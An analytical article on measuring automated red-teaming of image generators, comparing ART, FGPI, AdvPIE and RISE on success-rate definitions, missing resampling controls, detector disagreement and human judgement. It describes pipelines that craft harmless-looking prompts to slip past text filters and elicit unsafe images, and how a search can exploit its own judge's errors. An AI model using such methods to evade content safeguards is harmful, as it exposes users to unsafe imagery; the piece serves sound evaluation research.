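Xu and colleagues also tested FGPI from gallery prompts on four other image models. After five rounds, it was zero to five points ahead of the formula, with the largest lead on Stable Diffusion XL (94.3% against 89.3%). They give no results on those models for prompts written from scratch, so the fairer baseline isn't available.

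FGPI's win over ART is also hard to interpret because the two success rates count attempts differently. FGPI's 76.6% was the share of runs that succeeded within three rounds, or up to four prompts, while ART's 50.9% was the share of individual prompts that succeeded. After one round, FGPI was at 47.1%, slightly behind ART. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many conclusions about red-teaming methods rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of success rates, and this looks like such a comparison.

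### Why the formula is too generous to fresh attempts

FGPI's feedback may still be useful. The formula assumes that every target is equally difficult, but some harmful images are much harder to get than others. The easy ones are produced in early rounds, so the runs that remain mostly have hard targets.

Suppose, as an invented example, that half the targets have a 60% chance of success per attempt and the other half have an 8% chance. The average is 34%, almost exactly FGPI's starting rate. Fresh attempts without feedback would reach only 50% after two tries, 63% after four and 69% after six. FGPI's 87.7% would be 18 points higher than the result of six fresh attempts, which would suggest that the feedback helps a lot.

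FGPI's results on DALL·E 3, a commercial OpenAI model, varied widely by category. Overall, the success rate with safe prompts rose from 52.1% to 84.3% in three rounds, below the 94.8% predicted by the formula. In the sexual category, the number of trials that had produced an unsafe image rose only from 5 of 20 before any feedback to 6 after three rounds. In each of the other six categories, it reached at least 18 of 20.

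On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the categories were more alike, so applying the formula to each category separately lowers the prediction for six attempts by only two points. Targets within a category could still vary a lot, and the published totals don't show how much.

The rounds do seem to have helped in one category, "shocking" images. On the same model, FGPI went from 23 successes out of 80 to 47 after one round and 77 after three, counting both safe and unsafe prompts. Four independent attempts at the starting rate would give about 59. The share of unsolved runs that each round solved also rose, from 42% in the first round to about 70% in each of the next two. This is the clearest sign of progress in FGPI's results, though it may just write good prompts of this kind from scratch.

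The comparison is also unfair to FGPI because a rewrite has to start from a prompt that has just failed. If the scene is a poor choice, changing a few details may not help, while a fresh prompt can use a different scene. The feedback might therefore be useful but only make up for the bad starting point. Still, a tester who only wants to find the generator's failures can simply start over, so the feedback is worth using only if it works better than a fresh prompt.

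### An equal-budget test with harmless pictures

Outside red-teaming, *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback with redrawing when both could make the same number of images. Each scene combined five to seven requirements, such as particular objects, colours and positions.

In the redrawing condition, an image model drew the same prompt repeatedly from different random noise, and a vision-language model picked the best picture. In the feedback condition, a critic examined each picture and wrote a correction. The critic could go back to the previous picture, start a new one, or have an image editor apply the correction to the current one. The last column again applies the formula to the single-image success rate.

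| Images made | Redrawing only | Rounds with a critic | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 35.6% | 37.2% | 54.2% |
| 4 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 79.0% |
| 8 | 44.8% | 60.0% | 95.6% |
| 16 | 52.1% | 69.2% | 99.8% |

With 16 images, the critic added 17 percentage points. Two parallel searches of eight rounds each did about as well as one search of 16 rounds, at 69.6%.

The formula predicts near-certain success after 16 draws, but the redrawing column shows only 52.1%. Part of the gap comes from the selection step, since the vision-language model could overlook a correct picture among the 16. Most of it is probably because hard scenes remain hard on every draw. If fresh attempts in FGPI's tests fell short of the formula by a similar amount, much of the gain from extra rounds would come from its feedback.

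Independent retries would probably fall short of critic-guided rounds by less in red-teaming, because each new red-team prompt changes the scene, while Jaiswal and colleagues redrew the same one. Their critic's task was also easier than a red-team critic's. An image editor can fix one detail and leave the rest of the picture alone, but a new prompt makes the target model draw everything again, and details that were right may be lost. Their prompts also didn't have to pass a text judge.

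A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a setup with a critic and a prompt writer. The task was to remove objects from a scene one at a time. When a removal went wrong, the critic explained the mistake and another model reworded the instruction. By human judgement, this solved 43 of 56 scenes completely, compared with 36 when the editor made four attempts at each step and a model chose the best (counts calculated from the published percentages). The seven-scene difference could be chance, but it is in the same direction as the larger experiment's result.

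### The missing control

Red-teaming needs the same kind of test, one that keeps the writer, target model, judges and number of images the same and removes only the feedback. In the control condition, the writer would receive the category and keywords each time and produce a new prompt without seeing the previous image, verdict or critique.

A second control could have the writer revise its last prompt without any feedback. Comparing the two controls would show how much worse it is to rewrite a failed prompt than to write a new one, and comparing the second with the full system would show what the feedback adds. Neither control requires new software. Xu and colleagues already had FGPI write 560 prompts from scratch, so five more batches for the same categories and keywords would have provided the first control.

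AdvPIE's ablations don't show whether more rounds help beyond simply trying again, because the version without structured feedback still used earlier scores to adjust its word choice. So far, I have found no image red-teaming study from 2025 or 2026 with a matched resampling control.

*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question, since it at least states how many images each system requested. It reimplements FGPI from its published description and tests it on a recent FLUX model with a fairly permissive moderation filter. Under a strict image judge, 2.9% of FGPI's images counted as violations, compared with 2.5% for the same kind of prompt writer without the training. Training with a better judge raised the figure to 8.3%. With a stricter moderation filter, both trained versions dropped to zero.

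This test removes the training but keeps the feedback, so it doesn't show whether more rounds help beyond simply trying again. It also used only 75 starting prompts with five rewrites each, too few to draw conclusions from a difference of 0.4 points. But it does show that an elaborate pipeline may add little to its own base model, which is why every paper should include that baseline.

Kharlapenko and colleagues include one comparison with a matched budget of about 5,000 images, between their system, RISE, and RPG-RT, which trains a separate writer for each target model. The comparison measures how varied the prompts are, not how often they succeed. RPG-RT's prompts stayed much closer to the human-written examples it started from.

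### Do later prompts succeed more often?

Per-round success rates largely separate the benefit of later rounds from the effect of simply trying more times. If 20% of prompts succeed in round 5 and 40% in round 50, extra attempts alone can't explain the rise, because each rate covers only that round's prompts.

Ma and colleagues plot AdvPIE's success rate on Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 over several hundred rounds, which they call iterations. The rate dips slightly at first, climbs until about round 250 and then flattens. They attribute the dip to the prompt writer having too little feedback early on.

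They don't specify whether the curve is cumulative, but it dips, so it can't be the share of runs with at least one success, which never falls. It could be the success rate in each round or a running average over all prompts so far. A rise in either would be evidence of improvement, since a running average rises only when new prompts succeed more often than the earlier ones did on average. For example, if the average rose from 20% after 100 rounds to 30% after 200, the second hundred prompts must have succeeded 40% of the time.

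AdvPIE's curve is therefore better evidence of learning than FGPI's table. This fits the designs, since only AdvPIE has a memory of earlier attempts. But Ma and colleagues don't plot a matching curve for a version without the critic's comments, so most of the rise could come from the memory.

The curve also doesn't measure variety. A prompt writer that keeps reusing one reliable idea, as FLIRT's did, can succeed more often while discovering little that is new. A count of distinct successes per round would show whether this happened.

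The extra rounds also require much more time and many more images. The main experiments stopped after 20 rounds. At about 20 seconds per round, 250 rounds take roughly 83 minutes for each starting prompt, not counting the time to generate the 750 images.

RISE is a second case where later attempts did better. It revises written strategies rather than individual prompts, and a language model uses each strategy to write many prompts. The system makes 2,500 image requests while improving the strategies, then freezes the best five and makes another 1,500 requests with them. The table shows, for the nudity tests, the share of prompts for which people confirmed a violation in at least one of three images.

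| Target model | While improving strategies | With the best five fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 5.2% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 5.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5% | 3.3% |

The second column comes from new prompts, so it doesn't just reflect the strategies' earlier luck. Some of the rise is still to be expected, because the first stage deliberately tries many bad ideas. Kharlapenko and colleagues also report that success fell several-fold when the same search revised prompts directly instead of strategies. When successes are this rare, a single failed prompt may contain too little information to be worth improving.

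Testers could also check whether the prompts themselves improved during a run. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes measuring each attack's success rate by running it many times on a text model, without any chat history. For an image model, a tester could generate 50 new images from each run's first prompt and 50 from its last. If the first umbrella prompt produces rain in 5 images and the last in 30, the prompt improved over the rounds. If both produce rain in 5, the run ended because the target model happened to draw rain that time.

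## What counts as a success?

*ART* counts a prompt as a success if it passes the text detectors and at least one of six image detectors flags at least one of its five images. Each run produced 51 prompts, counting the first rewrite, and five runs in each of seven categories gave 1,785 prompts per target model. The paper reports success rates of 56.3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.9% on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 63.3% on Stable Diffusion XL.

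Every part of that rule affects the percentage. The same pipeline would have had a very different success rate if the researchers had divided by a different number of prompts, drawn one image, used one detector or counted whole runs.

### All prompts or only the safe ones

The three figures above divide the successes by all prompts, including the ones that the text detectors rejected. If we divide by safe prompts only, they rise to 64.2%, 66.3% and 72.7% (calculated from the published counts). The two rates are linked:

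$$
\frac{\text{successes}}{\text{all prompts}} = \frac{\text{safe prompts}}{\text{all prompts}} \times \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{safe prompts}}
$$

The difference is largest for Groot, an earlier system that rewrites openly harmful prompts to sound harmless. ART tested 33 of Groot's published prompts in each category on Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the sexual category, only two of the 33 passed the text detectors, and both led to a flagged image. Groot's success rate in that category is therefore 100% if only the prompts that passed are counted, or 6% if all 33 are.

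Over all seven categories, the choice decides which system wins:

| | Groot | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 231 | 1,785 |
| Safe prompts | 101 (43.7%) | 1,563 (87.6%) |
| Successes | 70 | 1,004 |
| Success rate, all prompts | 30.3% | 56.3% |
| Success rate, safe prompts | 69.3% | 64.2% |

Dividing successes by all prompts seems better for comparing pipelines, because otherwise a writer that gets only two prompts past the text detectors could score 100%. The success rate among safe prompts is more useful to a developer who already has a text filter and wants to know what happens to the prompts that pass it.

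The table understates Groot's performance, since Groot's published prompts targeted DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. Xu and colleagues also ran Groot's search themselves on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with different text detectors. This time 95.7% of its prompts passed, and its success rate over all prompts was 52.4%.

Commercial services refuse some requests, so researchers must also choose whether to count refusals as failures. DALL·E 3 refused 17 of FGPI's first 140 prompts. Xu and colleagues kept the refusals in the denominator and got a success rate of 52.1%. Without them, it would have been 59.3%.

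### One image or the worst of five

The more images the target model generates from a prompt, the more likely at least one is unsafe. If each image independently has a 10% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe image is 10% with one image, 27% with the three that AdvPIE uses, and 41% with the five that ART and FGPI use.

Drawing several images per prompt also changes what the success rate measures. In the search for rain, suppose that 10% of prompts always make model A draw rain and the rest never do, while model B draws rain 10% of the time whatever the prompt. Both models put rain in 10% of their images, but with five images per prompt, A's success rate is still 10% while B's is 41%. The single-image rate is closer to what happens to ordinary users who type a prompt once, and ART is meant to protect those users.

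Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect when they tested text models at different temperatures. The share of single responses that their judge counted as harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response in 49 tries rose with the temperature. Many requests that had almost never worked began to work occasionally, so 49 tries were enough to get a harmful response.

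ART doesn't report a single-image success rate, but its detector counts give a range for it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, between 21% and 52% of the images from safe prompts set off at least one detector, compared with 64.2% of the prompts.

### One detector or any of six

ART's six image detectors disagree widely. The table totals their alarms on Stable Diffusion 1.5 across all categories. The last column gives the alarms for images the same model generated from ordinary photo captions.

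| Detector | ART's prompts (7,815 images) | Photo captions (1,240 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Q16 (inappropriate content in general) | 1,616 (20.7%) | 12 (1.0%) |
| Q16, fine-tuned | 1,182 (15.1%) | 3 (0.2%) |
| Multi-head detector | 611 (7.8%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| Second "not safe for work" detector | 308 (3.9%) | 0 |
| Stable Diffusion's safety filter | 189 (2.4%) | 4 (0.3%) |
| First "not safe for work" detector | 140 (1.8%) | 1 (0.1%) |

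If Stable Diffusion's own safety filter had been the only detector that counted, ART could have had at most 189 successes, or 10.6% instead of 56.3%. Part of the gap exists because this filter focuses on sexual content and most of ART's categories cover something else, which is a separate problem from how often each detector is wrong.

Rare alarms add up quickly when a single flagged image counts as a success. *ART* used 255 captions from MSCOCO, a public collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. The text detectors passed 248 of them, and 16 of those led to at least one flagged image, a success rate of 6.3% over all 255 captions. *ART* attributes this mainly to the detectors' sensitivity. It reports no human check of the flagged images, so a few may have been real failures.

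A single detector looking at a single caption image raised an alarm only 0.3% of the time. But each caption went through 30 such checks, with five images and six detectors. More prompts increase the total further. If a run can try ten independent captions and stops at the first alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is

$$
1 - (1 - 0.063)^{10} \approx 48\%
$$

A "pipeline" that picks photo captions at random could therefore claim to solve nearly half its runs.

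ART counts individual prompts, so its 56.3% should be compared with 6.3%. False alarms at the caption rate would be far too few to explain the gap. But captions are an easy test. *ART* notes that many of its successes in the violence and illegal activity categories contain guns, wars and ruins, and a detector that rarely flags a picture of a kitchen may often flag a harmless picture of a ruin. A stricter test would use harmless prompts on equally dramatic subjects.

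Human evaluation still needs a rule for how many raters must agree that an attack succeeded. Ma and colleagues had three people assess 220 prompt-image pairs from each system on each target model. For AdvPIE on FLUX, the success rate was 2.0% if all three had to agree, 11.0% if two were enough and 37.0% if one was. The rule can also change how the systems rank. On Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5, FLIRT led ART when a majority was enough, but ART led 1.0% to 0.0% when all three had to agree. These differences amount to only a few pairs.

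### Prompts or runs

In Xu and colleagues' comparison on Stable Diffusion 2.1, FGPI's 76.6% is the share of runs that succeeded within four prompts, while ART's 50.9% is the share of single prompts that succeeded. FGPI's per-prompt rate can be roughly estimated from the published totals. FGPI began with 560 prompts, rewrote the 403 that had failed, and then rewrote the 296 that were still unsolved. Between 131 and 296 runs went on to a third rewrite. FGPI therefore tried between 1,390 and 1,555 prompts for its 429 successes, a per-prompt rate of 28% to 31%, well below ART's 50.9%.

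In the other direction, suppose ART also had four prompts per run. If they were independent, 94% of its runs would contain a success.

| Unit | FGPI | ART |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompts | 28–31% | 50.9% |
| Runs of up to four prompts | 76.6% | 94%, if prompts are independent |

Both conversions overstate ART's performance relative to FGPI's. FGPI stops once it succeeds, so its later prompts all go to the harder cases. ART's prompts build on each other, so four of them would probably succeed in fewer runs than four independent prompts would. Xu and colleagues also don't specify how many rounds came before each of ART's 560 prompts. Even so, the conversions remove the main evidence that FGPI is better than ART, without proving the reverse.

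FGPI's rewriting may not have produced all 429 successes either. Of the 560 gallery prompts, 157 met the success condition before FGPI changed them. If those runs ended immediately, as the description of the system implies, 37% of FGPI's successes were unmodified gallery prompts.

The published rates for the three-exchange version of FGPI also need adjusting. Correcting the apparent column swap mentioned earlier lowers its success rates with safe prompts from 76.4% to 75.7% on the gallery prompts and from 80.1% to 78.4% on the set of sexual and other unsafe prompts.

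### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in research on text models. One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. For its own attack, the study sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. It sampled only one response per request for the rival. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival with a new treatment to three-year survival with the old one.

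They consider a comparison meaningful when it meets two conditions, conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence requires the two rates to estimate quantities worth comparing. FGPI's share of runs and ART's share of prompts fail this condition, and larger samples or perfect judges wouldn't fix this. Measurement validity requires each test to measure its quantity accurately.

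A test can fail the second condition before any model responds if its requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published benchmark. By their reading of OpenAI's policy, only one clearly violated it, seven were borderline and two were fine.

ART wrote new prompts for each target model, so its three success rates reflect differences between the prompts as well as between the models. The paper nevertheless attributes the higher rate on Stable Diffusion XL to that model's greater size. When Xu and colleagues tried the same 560 gallery prompts on all three models, the rates were much closer: 30.7% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 28.0% on 2.1 and 31.1% on XL.

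*ART* also gives no error bars, because the researchers did not consider statistical significance crucial for their experiments. The 1.6-point gap between versions 1.5 and 2.1 would be about one standard error even if all the prompts were independent, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Variety, transfer and cost

A pipeline can have a high success rate while finding the same failure over and over. ART therefore measured how varied its prompts were in two ways.

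Self-BLEU measures how many of each prompt's words and short word sequences also appear in the other prompts, averaged over all prompts. Researchers usually report 1 minus this average, so a higher number means more varied wording.

Embedding distance measures shared meaning. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called a vector, and prompts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors $u$ and $v$, the distance is

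$$
1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}
$$

The study then averages over pairs of prompts. "A cat under an umbrella at dusk" and "evening, some feline beneath a parasol" share almost no words, so they count as very different under Self-BLEU, but their embedding distance should be small.

ART's prompts were more varied than those of a rival system, Curiosity, on both measures. Xu and colleagues used only Self-BLEU and found FGPI's successful prompts more varied than the gallery prompts it started from. However, Self-BLEU tends to be higher, indicating more overlap, for larger sets, and the gallery set was larger. The two papers also measured different sets of prompts, all those generated for ART and only the successful ones for FGPI. Neither measure takes the images into account, so fifty differently worded prompts could all expose the same weakness.

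Transfer is the share of successful prompts that also work on another target model. Xu and colleagues tried FGPI's successful prompts from each of four models on the other three, with five images per prompt. Between 70% and 88% worked again. Their table gives 100% for each prompt's original model, but only because they had selected prompts that worked there. Without new images from the original model, it is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from changing models and how much from changing the random noise.

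High transfer could mean that the models share a weakness, or that the prompts describe something unsafe fairly plainly and the text detectors missed it.

*ART*'s comparison on FLUX is less even. Among safe prompts, ART's succeeded 72.7% of the time (calculated from the category counts) and those from the Adversarial Nibbler contest 61.4%. The researchers conclude that ART generalises better, but only the contest's figure measures transfer, because ART ran its search on FLUX itself while the contest's volunteers had found their prompts on other models.

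Effort per success is the easiest of these measures to calculate, and probably the most useful to someone with a fixed budget. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ART used about 9,600 images to find 1,004 successes, counting both the search and the final check. That is nine or ten images per success, compared with 78 per caption that set off an alarm. At 20 seconds per round, the search took about 36 seconds per success. In Xu and colleagues' test, ART needed about two prompts per success and FGPI needed between 3.2 and 3.6. These figures count repeated discoveries of the same failure as separate successes and leave out the time people would need to check them.

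### How old are the target models?

Most of the published rates come from models that are between two and four years old.

| Target model | Released | Success rates from |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 | 2022 | ART, FGPI; AdvPIE on safety-trained versions |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | ART, FGPI |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2023 | FGPI |
| DALL·E 3 | 2023 | FGPI |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | ART, FGPI, AdvPIE |
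| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | AdvPIE |

AdvPIE also reports results for a commercial Stable Diffusion service. ART tests some of its prompts on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, but reports only examples of unsafe images, without success rates.

ART and FGPI tested the open models without the safety filters that can block a finished image. This makes sense for studying the model itself, but a product with those filters would show fewer unsafe images.

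For more recent commercial models, the best figures come from RISE and are all below 10% on GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. Comparing them with ART's 63.3% would not show that image generators have become much safer. RISE's figures cover only nudity, use three images per prompt and rely on people instead of ART's six detectors, so the comparison would not meet the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions.

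### What a study should report

Not every red-team needs a success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that red-teaming can provide examples of what a system does wrong, which developers can act on without a percentage. When a study uses a success rate to rank systems, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the rate estimates, checking that the requests are really harmful, and reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and method.

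For pipelines that test image generators, a study should report at least:

- the number of prompts tried, safe prompts and successes, with refusals listed separately
- the number of images per prompt, and how many of them the judges flagged
- the results for each detector alone, as well as the rule for combining them
- the limit on rounds and images per run, and the success rate after each round
- the success rate of harmless prompts under the same rule, and of fresh prompts written without feedback
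- the spread between repeated runs
- the number of distinct failures, and the images and time needed for each
- the target model's exact version, the test date and the filters that were switched on

Most of this requires no new experiments, only a log with one line for each image. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the problems they describe often can't be corrected afterwards without records this detailed. They had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't enough.

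## Can the judges be trusted?

Even a complete log of every image records only the judges' verdicts, not whether they were correct. Wrong verdicts do more damage in these pipelines than in an ordinary test, because the search tends to repeat whatever the judges approve.

### How a search magnifies mistakes

Suppose the image judge in the search for rain mistakes garden sprinklers for rain. The prompt writer can choose from 100 kinds of scene, and none of its prompts mentions rain. Two of the scenes make the target model draw real rain, five make it draw sprinklers, and the other 93 produce neither. If the writer picks scenes at random, its measured success rate is 7%, but its true rate is 2%.

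If the writer sticks with the first scene that works, its success rate rises to nearly 100%, but the chance that it has settled on real rain is only two in seven, or 29%. In the other 71% of runs, all the successes are sprinklers. The same mistake by the judge now adds about 71 points to the success rate, even though the judge is no less accurate than before.

Looking for safe prompts makes this problem worse, because truly harmless prompts rarely produce harmful pictures. It may be easier to find a harmless picture that the image judge wrongly labels harmful, or a plainly harmful prompt that the text judge wrongly labels safe, and both count as successes.

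FGPI is fully exposed to this risk because it uses the same verdict to end a run and to count it as solved. ART runs its judges only after the last round, although it used some of the same detectors to filter its training data.

### Gemma as guide and grader

Ma and colleagues describe AdvPIE's final judges as independent of the critic, but the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 does both jobs. They list only one graphics card for Gemma, so the critic and the final judge were apparently the same running copy.

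If AdvPIE had learned to exploit Gemma's mistakes, its lead over other systems should shrink under LLaVA Guard, which does not influence the search. The table shows AdvPIE's lead in percentage points, calculated from the published success rates.

| Target model | Over FLIRT, Gemma | Over FLIRT, LLaVA Guard | Over ART, Gemma | Over ART, LLaVA Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −2.8 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 8.9 |
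| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 11.0 |
| FLUX | 9.4 | 9.1 | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| Stable Diffusion commercial service | 12.2 | 9.0 | 10.3 | 8.0 |

AdvPIE's lead over FLIRT is clearly larger under Gemma than under LLaVA Guard on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and the commercial service. The lead barely changes on two other models, and on Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 AdvPIE loses under Gemma but narrowly wins under LLaVA Guard. This is weak evidence that Gemma's scores are biased towards AdvPIE.

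Comparing AdvPIE with FLIRT is also a poor way to test whether AdvPIE benefits from exploiting Gemma's mistakes. The researchers changed FLIRT's score to match AdvPIE's, so Gemma may have guided both searches. If so, both methods could benefit from its mistakes, and those gains would partly cancel out in the comparison.

ART is a better comparison because it never receives Gemma's ratings. On four of the five target models, AdvPIE's lead over ART is slightly larger when Gemma is the judge than when LLaVA Guard is, but Gemma flags more images from every system, which widens leads in percentage points. Gemma counted 31% to 45% more successes than LLaVA Guard for ART and 18% to 38% more for AdvPIE. If AdvPIE had specialised in fooling Gemma, the increase should have been larger for AdvPIE, but it was larger for ART on every target model.

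The self-harm category shows the same thing. On Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1, AdvPIE's success rate was 33.5% under Gemma and 8.2% under LLaVA Guard. ART's rates were 35.5% and 8.2%. Gemma seems to apply a much broader definition of self-harm than LLaVA Guard, whichever system produced the picture.

These comparisons can't detect mistakes that Gemma and LLaVA Guard share, and they may well share some because both are vision-language models. A direct test would be to run AdvPIE twice, once with each model as the critic, and have both models grade both runs. If each run scored higher with its own critic than with the other model, that would be good evidence of exploitation. People would still have to check for shared mistakes.

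### Why extra detectors help only partly

*ART* uses one additional text detector and three additional image detectors for the final judging, because its models might overfit the detectors that filtered the training data.

The extra text detector, Llama Guard, makes the test stricter because a prompt is rejected if any detector flags it. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Llama Guard flagged 43 of ART's 1,785 prompts, or 2.4%, while the three older text detectors flagged 30, 95 and 101 (totals calculated from the published table). It also flagged 101 of Groot's 231 prompts, so it was not simply lenient. ART's mild wording therefore seems to get past more than just the detectors used in its training.

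The extra image detectors make the test easier to pass, since a flag from any one detector is enough. If an old detector mistakes a ruin for violence, the picture counts as a success even when the other five detectors classify it as safe. To guard against overfitting, the researchers could have reported a success rate based on the new detectors alone.

Even that would not be a fully independent check. One of the new image detectors is a fine-tuned version of Q16, which had filtered the training images. According to *ART*, the same three authors from Asia labelled the data for this detector and for another new one, the multi-head detector, while mostly North Americans labelled the data for the original Q16. The paper reports some disagreement between the two groups and states a hope to involve people from Europe, Africa and South America in future.

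The choice of detector can matter more than the choice of pipeline. When Quaye and colleagues expanded the contest's prompts in 2025, they ran three detectors over the more than 138,000 resulting images. The success rate was 36%, 31% or 12%, depending on the detector.

### What people made of AdvPIE's results

For the human check, Ma and colleagues had three trained annotators assess 3,520 prompt-image pairs, 220 for each combination of system and target model. The annotators first discussed some examples to agree on what counts as an implicit risk. They then independently judged whether each prompt would look harmless to a human moderator and whether the image was harmful.

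On FLUX, AdvPIE's success rate was 11.0% by majority vote, compared with 58.7% under Gemma.

These figures measure slightly different things. Gemma's rate is the share of prompts with at least one harmful image out of three, while the annotators judged pairs of one prompt and one image. If each prompt counted in Gemma's rate had only one harmful image, a randomly chosen image would have been harmful 19.6% of the time. That would explain much of the gap, but 19.6% is still well above 11.0%.

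How much the gap means depends on how the researchers picked the pairs, which they don't explain. If they sampled from all attempts, 11.0% is an estimate of the success rate for single images. If they sampled only from attempts that Gemma had counted as successes, people confirmed one in nine, and the true rate would be about 6.5%. The numbers are also slightly inconsistent, because nearly all the published percentages are multiples of 0.5, which fits 200 pairs better than 220.

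A pair could fail for two reasons. People may have found the image harmless although Gemma flagged it, or they may have found the prompt harmful although the moderation service passed it. The annotators answered both questions, but the paper reports only the combined result. An 11% success rate could mean that people found 55% of the prompts harmless and 20% of the images from those prompts harmful, or that they found 20% of the prompts harmless and 55% of the images from those prompts harmful. A developer would fix the image judge in the first case and the text filter in the second.

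There is some evidence for both causes:

- **Prompts:** In one published run against the commercial service, all 20 rewrites passed the service's filter, although they describe blood, wounds or gruesome scenes in plain words. Few people would call them harmless.
- **Images:** On the same service, AdvPIE's success rate under Gemma was higher for spam (58%) than for violence (48%). The spam category includes pop-up advertisements and online casinos, which many people would not consider harmful to look at.

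Gemma may have wrongly flagged between 10% and 54% of the images that people did not consider harmful, depending on how many of each prompt's three images it flagged. This range assumes that the images were the only problem, that the pairs were a random sample, and that Gemma caught every image that people considered harmful. Publishing the two answers separately would make it possible to measure the rate instead of guessing it.

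The annotators also disagreed a lot. For 37.0% of the FLUX pairs, at least one annotator found a success, and for about 26% of the pairs, only one did. Assuming each annotator's two answers were combined before the votes were counted, the average annotator found a success in 16.7% of pairs. Three people voting at random at that rate would reach a majority on 7.4% of pairs, not far below the 11.0% on which the annotators did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the annotators' agreement was about 0.16.

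Still, the study supports AdvPIE's ranking. By majority vote, its success rate was at least twice ART's on FLUX and both versions of Safe Stable Diffusion. It was also more than twice FLIRT's on FLUX and Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1, and nearly twice FLIRT's on version 1.5. These relative leads are wider than under Gemma. The study gives much less support to the researchers' conclusion that the prompts are "genuinely benign in appearance yet reliably elicit harmful visual content", because a majority-vote success rate of 11% to 15% across the four target models is too low to call reliable.

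### Whose judgement counts?

Three annotators who trained together may still differ from other people. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Whose View of Safety?* with 1,000 prompt-image pairs from the Adversarial Nibbler contest. They recruited 637 raters from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three age groups and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 pairs on a five-point scale for harm to themselves and to others. The resulting dataset is called DIVE.

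Agreement among the raters was only 0.24 on a similar scale. The researchers deliberately chose pairs that had divided the contest's professional raters, so this figure may overstate how much people disagree about typical images. But an automated search for harmless-looking prompts probably finds many borderline cases too.

The average differences between groups were small. A random woman rated harm to herself higher than a random man rated harm to himself with a probability of 0.55, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The figure was 0.57 for Black and White raters and 0.503 for the youngest and oldest groups. Most of the disagreement must therefore be between individuals within the same group.

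Small differences can still change the outcome for particular pictures. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five people and looked for pairs that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Among the 450 pairs about bias, they found 24 to 28 of these for each of three groups: South Asian, Latino and Black raters. Black raters in the youngest age group agreed with each other nearly 40% more than they agreed with raters outside the group. All the raters lived in the United States or the United Kingdom, so the study probably misses larger differences between countries.

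Professional raters have blind spots too. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) found that diverse raters often flagged images reflecting social bias that experts had called safe. For some violent images, the experts raised flags and the diverse raters did not.

Rastogi and colleagues then compared the contest's professional raters with two safety models, LlavaGuard (the "LLaVA Guard" of AdvPIE's tests) and ShieldGemma. The professional raters flagged 24% of the pairs, LlavaGuard 34% and ShieldGemma 25%. All three flagged only 9% of the same pairs, all three passed 51%, and they disagreed on the remaining 40%. All three also missed many cases of bias that the diverse raters flagged.

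Two judges can therefore give a pipeline similar overall success rates while counting different images as successes. This matters most to a developer who wants to use the successful prompts to repair a model.

The same study gives a reason to be careful with small judges. A Gemma model with four billion parameters, the same size as AdvPIE's critic, rated the pairs using the human raters' instructions. Its ratings barely correlated with people's (0.024, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers told it to answer as a member of a particular demographic group, the correlation rose to 0.23. The test was unusually hard because the pairs were disputed, but a judge whose performance changes this much with its instructions needs checking each time someone rewords those instructions.

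### How accurate are current judges?

Some judges do well on less disputed images. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) compared three judges with human labels on 400 randomly chosen generated images. Two annotators labelled the images separately, with an agreement of 0.786, and settled their differences by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, one of ART's image judges, matched the final labels on 59.0% of the images, a classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion project on 73.5%, and a moderation service on 89.2%.

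Whether 89.2% is good enough depends on how common real failures are. Let $r$ be the true share of unsafe images, $\alpha$ the share of safe images that the judge wrongly flags and $\beta$ the share of unsafe images that it misses. The measured rate is

$$
q = r(1-\beta) + (1-r)\,\alpha
$$

The table assumes that both error rates are 10.8%, which would give 89.2% agreement. The study's actual errors may be less evenly divided.

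| True share of unsafe images | Measured share | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 89% |
| 20% | 26.5% | 67% |
| 5% | 14.7% | 30% |
| 1% | 11.6% | 8% |

This judge would work well on a target model that fails half the time, but most of its flags would be wrong on one that rarely fails. The failure rate it measured would never be much below 11%, so it could not have measured the rates below 10% that RISE's human raters confirmed on recent commercial models.

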